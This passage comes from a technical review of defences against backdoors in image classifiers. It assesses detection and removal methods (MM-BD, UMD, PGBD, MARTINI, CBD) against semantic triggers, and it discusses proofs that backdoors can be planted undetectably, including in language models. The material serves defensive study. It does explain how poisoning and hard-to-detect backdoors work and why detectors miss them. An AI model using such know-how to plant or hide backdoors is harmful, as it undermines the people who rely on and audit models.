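There are several reasons to doubt it would work so neatly. Yang and colleagues say their assumption about the weights holds for multiclass versions of the support vector machine and the perceptron, two classic linear classifiers. But when the usual multiclass perceptron makes a mistake, it adds the example to the correct class's weights and subtracts it from the weights of the class it wrongly chose. A clean class's weights can therefore contain traces of other classes' examples. The restriction doesn't remove these traces, so the clean class may score above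 0.

The derivation also uses all of a class's training examples. In practice the defender has about ten pictures, and the penalty only discourages similarity to them, so a clean class in a real network will keep some margin. The size of that margin probably depends on the architecture, the training and the overall scale of the logits, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

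The trigger may also resemble the target class's natural features. Yang and colleagues measured this resemblance by cosine similarity in a late layer. It was between 0.21 and 0.33 for six of eight triggers and about 0.6 for the other two. For those two, suppressing the class's features would probably suppress much of the trigger as well.

MM-BD's ten-target experiment suggests that a threshold from outside the model can work, but its developers had clean models for comparison. It is still unclear whether CSO makes clean scores similar enough across models for a defender to do without clean models. The detection rates that Yang and colleagues report are not enough to answer this. That would take the scores themselves, from clean models of many kinds and from models with a growing number of targets.

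### How far the methods carry over to semantic backdoors

The three papers report no tests on natural triggers, and Berta and colleagues didn't include any of these detectors in their comparison. The closest evidence on trigger inversion is their test of K-Arm, which mostly did no better than guessing even though they ran it on every pair of classes. UMD also starts by looking for a small trigger for each pair, so it might well fail at the same step.

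The expected-transferability test is probably the worst suited to natural features, because it works only if the trigger is close to the smallest change that fools the model. Painting a car green changes thousands of pixel values, but a much fainter change, fitted to the individual photograph, would usually be enough to cause a misclassification. The search would find the faint change, which is unlikely to work on other cars. The score would then stay below 1/2, as it does for a clean class.

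UMD's success depends largely on how the attacker uses the natural feature. If only green cars are sent to "frog", there is just one attacked pair, and UMD needs at least two pairs to form a cluster. It still detected eight of ten single-pair attacks with artificial triggers, because the trigger also sent pictures from other classes to the target. Green may not have this side effect, because the training set probably contains green trucks and other green objects with correct labels, which would teach the model that green alone doesn't mean "frog". In this respect, an ordinary semantic backdoor may resemble the mixed-label attacks that made detection harder for Yang and colleagues.

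An attacker could instead use one natural feature for every class, such as snow in the background, and send each class's snowy pictures to a different target class. UMD was designed for this kind of attack, but it would work only if its search can represent snow, which a fixed patch or pattern of pixels probably can't. For more complicated triggers, Xiang and colleagues use a version of the search that adds a common change to the activations in an early part of the network. Snow might change the activations of many pictures in roughly the same way, although it is uncertain whether the change would be small enough to stand out.

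Berta and colleagues' every-class attack, which adds a different category of outside images to each class, has no shared trigger or source class for UMD to detect. A picture of a flower is itself the trigger, so the backdoor works without changing any picture of a horse or ship. If pasting part of a flower onto any picture made the model classify it as a truck, and the other nine categories worked the same way, all 90 class pairs would be attacked and UMD would again have no clean pairs for comparison.

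MM-BD with CSO looks more promising because its search can produce a flower or a green car, and it doesn't need a source class or a small trigger. Berta and colleagues used a very similar search to produce their inverted images, and the resulting fruit-like "horses" show that such a search can sometimes uncover a natural trigger. However, they then compared the suspect model's outputs with those of reference models, and it isn't known whether the margin alone would reveal the backdoor.

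A natural trigger may also be a feature that the target class already has. Many frogs are green, so suppressing the features of "frog" could also suppress the trigger for the green-car backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case with an artificial attack, blending pieces of a dog's face into pictures of other animals and objects to make the model classify them as dogs. MM-BD with CSO detected at least 90% of these attacks, even when the face was clearly visible. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the attacker had added the pieces of face to the pictures and "dog" was the only target class.

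## Removing a backdoor without first finding its target class

A defender who doesn't trust any detector can try to clean every model as if it had a backdoor. Missed detections then no longer matter, but models without backdoors are cleaned too. If two models in 100 have a backdoor and cleaning lowers accuracy by five points, the 98 harmless models may lose that accuracy without any benefit.

SODA doesn't suit removal without a known target class, because its repair starts from a target class and a victim class. NAD and ANP need neither, but each left nine of Sun and colleagues' 14 semantic backdoors with a success rate of at least 15%.

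### Steering activations away from the target

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PGBD, a method that fine-tunes the suspect model on a few clean pictures while discouraging movement towards the target class.

Let f(x) be the list of activations that a picture x produces in the last convolutional layer. PGBD computes a prototype P_c for each class c, which is roughly the average of f(x) over the clean pictures of that class. The direction from class c to the target class t is then

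V_c = P_t − P_c

For each clean picture, PGBD also takes the squared distance from its own prototype, L_p = ‖f(x) − P_c‖². With respect to the activations, the gradient of this distance is 2(f(x) − P_c), which points from the prototype to the picture. The loss for fine-tuning is

L = L_o + λ · cos(∇L_p, V_c)

where L_o is the ordinary classification loss and λ is usually 10.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with the "car" prototype at (0, 0) and the "frog" prototype at (4, 0). A clean car at (1, 1) is shifted towards the frog prototype and has a cosine of 0.71, while a car at (−1, 1) is shifted away from it and has a cosine of −0.71. Fine-tuning lowers the cosine, so it moves the first car away from the frog prototype.

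None of these pictures contains the trigger. The method relies on the observation that, in a backdoored network, adding the trigger to a picture moves its activations roughly in the direction of V_c. If so, reducing how far the activations of clean pictures move that way should also weaken the features that the trigger uses. Amula and colleagues checked the direction in networks with artificial triggers and found a close match in the last layers.

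The basic version needs the target class, which it gets from Neural Cleanse. Amula and colleagues consider that prediction reliable, but Neural Cleanse didn't identify the right target in any of Sun and colleagues' 14 networks with semantic backdoors. A wrong prediction would shift the cars' classifications away from a class unrelated to the backdoor.

Another version, NT-PGBD, treats every class as the target in turn, so it doesn't need a guess at the target class. It makes three passes through the clean data per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on CIFAR-100, so the time grows with the number of classes, from 30 passes to 100.

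### PGBD's results on faces

The researchers built three face-recognition tasks with ten celebrities each. In the first, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses in unaltered photographs. In the other two, they used Snapchat filters to add a tattoo or a mask. These are semantic triggers only in the broad sense that includes accessories, but an attacker could wear any of them in front of a camera.

The table gives accuracy and then attack success rate, both in per cent. FT-SAM is a competing fine-tuning method that reduces the influence of neurons linked to the backdoor.

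| Trigger | No repair | PGBD | NT-PGBD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 93.3 / 86.2 | 71.7 / 5.0 | 63.3 / 1.7 | 89.4 / 26.0 |
| Tattoo | 78.4 / 72.1 | 86.5 / 2.4 | 74.3 / 3.8 | 92.3 / 9.2 |
| Mask | 69.2 / 99.7 | 63.5 / 3.3 | 54.0 / 0.4 | 75.9 / 48.2 |

Both versions of PGBD nearly eliminated the backdoors, but they left the models less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean pictures did, by about 6 points on tattoos, 10 on masks and 27 on sunglasses. Accuracy on the tattoo task rose with PGBD, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it further, to 92.3%. However, after ordinary fine-tuning the backdoors still worked between 21% and 74% of the time.

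The test sets were small. The accuracies before and after PGBD are consistent with test sets of about 60 photographs for the sunglasses task and 52 for each of the others, so the 22-point drop on sunglasses amounts to 13 photographs.

The March 2025 preprint of the same work, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, lists the same figures, 53.97% and 0.414%, for the mask trigger and for an unrelated attack on CIFAR-100. One pair is presumably a copying error, so one of the NT-PGBD results is in doubt. That leaves two solid results for this version, which needs no target class.

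Amula and colleagues score each result by averaging the fraction of the original accuracy that remains and the fraction of the attack success that is removed. On the faces, PGBD averages 0.93 and FT-SAM averages 0.84. An unchanged network already scores 0.5, so the scale makes every method look better than it is.

The only tests of NT-PGBD with several target classes used artificial triggers. In three all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rates from 85%, 82% and 66% to 1%, 10% and 5%. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points in the first case and fell by about 6 in the other two. These results are far better than Neural Cleanse's against ten targets, which makes sense because NT-PGBD never compares the classes. But all the classes in each attack shared one trigger. If each class had its own natural trigger, such as flowers for trucks and fish for horses, the triggered pictures wouldn't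 start out near any class's prototype, and it is unclear whether pushing ordinary horses away from trucks would weaken the flower trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger as a change of style

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) presents MARTINI, which returns to recovering the trigger but allows it to be much more than a patch. MARTINI generates pictures that set off the backdoor, labels them correctly, and retrains the model on them. SODA's repair does the same, but it changes the pixels of each picture separately, while MARTINI looks for one rule that transforms many pictures.

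Its generator closely follows the one in *DECK*, an earlier method with the same lead researcher. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet, turns a picture into abstract features. A transformation layer changes these features, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. The defender trains the transformation layer until the suspect model sorts the new pictures into a chosen class. Other loss terms keep each new picture similar to the original, smooth, and within the normal range of colours.

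The transformation layer computes each new value from the old value and its neighbours. In the simplest case, with a square of four pixels x₀ to x₃, the change to the first pixel is

δ₀ = (u₀ − 1) · x₀ + u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + u₃ · x₃

where the search chooses the numbers u. With u₀ = 0.8 and the others at zero, every pixel becomes 20% darker. A patch replaces what was there, whereas this rule depends on it, as a photographic filter does. The layer also divides the picture into a grid and uses different numbers in each part, so that it can darken the edges and tint the middle.

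DECK doesn't need to know the target class. It works through pairs of classes, each time choosing the pair whose distance is expected to increase most with hardening. The distance between two classes is how much pictures of one must be changed for the model to classify them as the other. MARTINI probably chooses its pairs the same way. It removed the backdoors from all 34 models in a test where each backdoor acted on a particular victim class. A method that had to guess the pair would have got some of them wrong.

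Across 14 attacks, MARTINI cut the average attack success rate from 96.6% to 5.2%, while the best of 12 competing methods lowered it only to 26.6%. MARTINI's search depends heavily on realistic pictures. In one network, it lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 1.4%, but removing any one of four terms that keep the pictures realistic left the rate between 32% and 43%.

The MARTINI paper calls many of these attacks semantic because the trigger varies with the picture and blends into it. The attacker still has to alter the picture, for example with an Instagram filter or a slight warp. None of the 14 attacks uses an unaltered photograph of a green car. The transformation layer could perhaps learn to turn red cars green, since it can shift colours. It is much less likely to work on an added-image backdoor, because the loss terms that preserve a picture's content would stop it from turning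 a horse into a flower.

The developers tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target of an attacker who knew about the defence, each in a separate network. After the repair, the attack's success rate was below 15% for every target. This is good evidence that the choice of target doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the method can handle several targets at once. If the method works through all the pairs, there is no obvious reason it would fail, though it would have to find more backdoors in the same number of rounds.

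MARTINI did badly in an outside test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which introduces an attack on pretrained image models, reports that applying MARTINI to one ResNet50 reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 62.0% without lowering the attack success rate. Further training on clean data brought accuracy back to 91.8%, but the attack still worked 81.5% of the time, far above the earlier 5.2%. The test covered only one network and a new kind of attack, and a repair method designed for CLIP models did defeat the same attack on five of those models.

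*DECK* found that ordinary training also leaves weaknesses that behave like backdoors, so someone who cleans every model isn't wasting effort on those without a backdoor. In one clean ImageNet model, little more than a change of colour tone made the model classify 96% of fish as birds. DECK increased the distances between classes in clean models by about 60% and lowered accuracy by 0.65 points on average.

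### Training a clean model from poisoned data

Someone who still has the training data can try to prevent the network from learning the backdoor. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD). Like SODA, CBD uses causal reasoning, but it applies a causal model to the data rather than intervening on the neurons of a finished network.

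The attacker influences both the picture X, by adding a trigger, and the label Y, by changing it. The attack B is therefore a confounder, like age in the example of the drug. It creates a link between triggers and labels that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. If the defender knew which pictures were poisoned, a standard formula would remove the confounding:

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, B = 0) · P(B = 0) + P(Y | X, B = 1) · P(B = 1)

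Since the defender doesn't know B, CBD uses a second network as a stand-in for it.

CBD trains the first network on the poisoned dataset for only about five passes, then freezes it. Zhang and colleagues found that by then the network's loss on the poisoned pictures was nearly zero, while it was still learning the clean ones, so it had mostly learned the backdoor.

The second network then trains from scratch, and each picture counts according to the weight

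w = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

An untrained ten-class network has a loss of about 2.3. If the first network's loss is 0.01 on a stamped picture and 0.5 on a clean one, their weights are 0.004 and 0.18, so the clean picture counts about 40 times as much as the stamped one.

CBD also trains the second network to have hidden activations that are statistically independent of the first network's. A third network, the discriminator, takes a list of activations from each network and is trained to tell whether both came from the same picture. The second network is trained to prevent this. A penalty on large activations discourages the second network from storing unnecessary details. After training, the defender keeps only the second network.

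In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with one picture in ten poisoned, CBD lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 1.6%. It lowered the average to 1.8% on traffic signs and, across four attacks, to 0.9% on a subset of ImageNet. Training took 11% to 17% longer than usual. When the data contained no poison, CBD reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points, so using it on every dataset would lose little accuracy.

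CBD doesn't compare classes, so it doesn't depend on an outlier test. But these attacks used artificial triggers with a single target class, and there is reason to expect CBD to do worse against other kinds. Like ABL, it assumes that a network learns the backdoor faster than the real task, which wasn't true of Wang, Tian and colleagues' attack with ten targets. Against such an attack, CBD would give the poisoned pictures more weight.

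A few relabelled green cars could cause the same reversal. Thirty such pictures would be 0.06% of CIFAR-10, and the lowest share that Zhang and colleagues tested was 1%. After five passes, the first network has trained on thousands of correctly labelled cars and probably still classifies the green ones as cars. If its loss on a green car labelled "frog" is 3, that picture's weight is 0.57, three times the weight of the clean picture in the example.

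To use CBD, the defender must also control the training, as a company does when it trains a model on data it has collected. CBD can't help the customer of a dishonest training service or someone who downloads a finished model.

### How far to trust reported removal rates

Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, but all five attacks they used have artificial triggers, so the results give no direct information about semantic triggers such as green cars.

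Two of the gaps they identify matter especially for blanket cleaning. Researchers often don't report what a defence does to a model without a backdoor, though most models cleaned this way would have none. The choice of settings can also bias the results. The PGBD preprint lists different settings for sunglasses, tattoos and masks, while the rival methods mostly ran with their defaults. But it also reports each rival's best pass out of 50, judged by a score that includes the attack success rate. A real defender has no triggered pictures, so they can't choose the settings or the best pass this way.

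A low attack success rate right after the repair may not last, either. According to *Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction*, models cleaned by existing unlearning methods remain vulnerable if an attacker injects a similar backdoor again, partly because remnants of the old shortcut survive.

A published removal rate is therefore best read as a measure of how well a method can work on the attacks its developers had in mind. For semantic triggers, the only evidence that a defender can remove a backdoor without first finding its target class comes from a few small face-recognition networks.

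### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest provider can deliver a model whose backdoor no efficient test will find. Anyone who holds the secret key can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. This result is a stronger reason to clean models without first detecting a backdoor than the failures of particular detectors are.

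Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first is that, for any kind of model, a tester who can't look inside it can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second covers testers who see all the weights and the training data, but they proved it only for certain simple networks with randomly chosen hidden features. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended this stronger kind of guarantee to neural networks that the provider has deliberately scrambled to hide how they work.

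The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The first result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The others need more specialised assumptions, which researchers also believe but haven't proved.

These results rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor. Comparing classes with one another or with reference models won't expose the backdoors constructed in the proofs, because any efficient test that distinguished the backdoored models from clean ones would contradict those proofs. The results don't show that green-car backdoors are undetectable. Anyone can photograph a green car, so a tester can find an input that reveals the backdoor by chance, which the first result rules out for the backdoors it covers. The proofs also assume that the attacker provides the model, and so has more control over it than an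 outsider who only relabels training pictures.

Removal doesn't face the same barrier. At the extreme, discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data removes any backdoor, even one that nobody could have found. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for guarantees that take less work than retraining. They proved that a defender can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor using only the model's answers, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical rule.

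The idea is easiest to see when the rule f is linear. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the model is right on 99% of ordinary inputs, but the attacker has made it wrong on x. The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If both inputs look like ordinary random inputs, each output has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is right at least 98% of the time, whatever the model does on x. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the median makes an error very unlikely.

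The guarantee depends on the true rule, which the attacker can't change, and makes no assumption about how the backdoor works. Nobody knows such a rule for photographs. Adding a random picture to a picture of a car gives a blur, and there is no known way to subtract the answers and get "car". PGBD, MARTINI and CBD have no comparable proof, and a defender couldn't measure whether these methods had worked against an undetectable backdoor.
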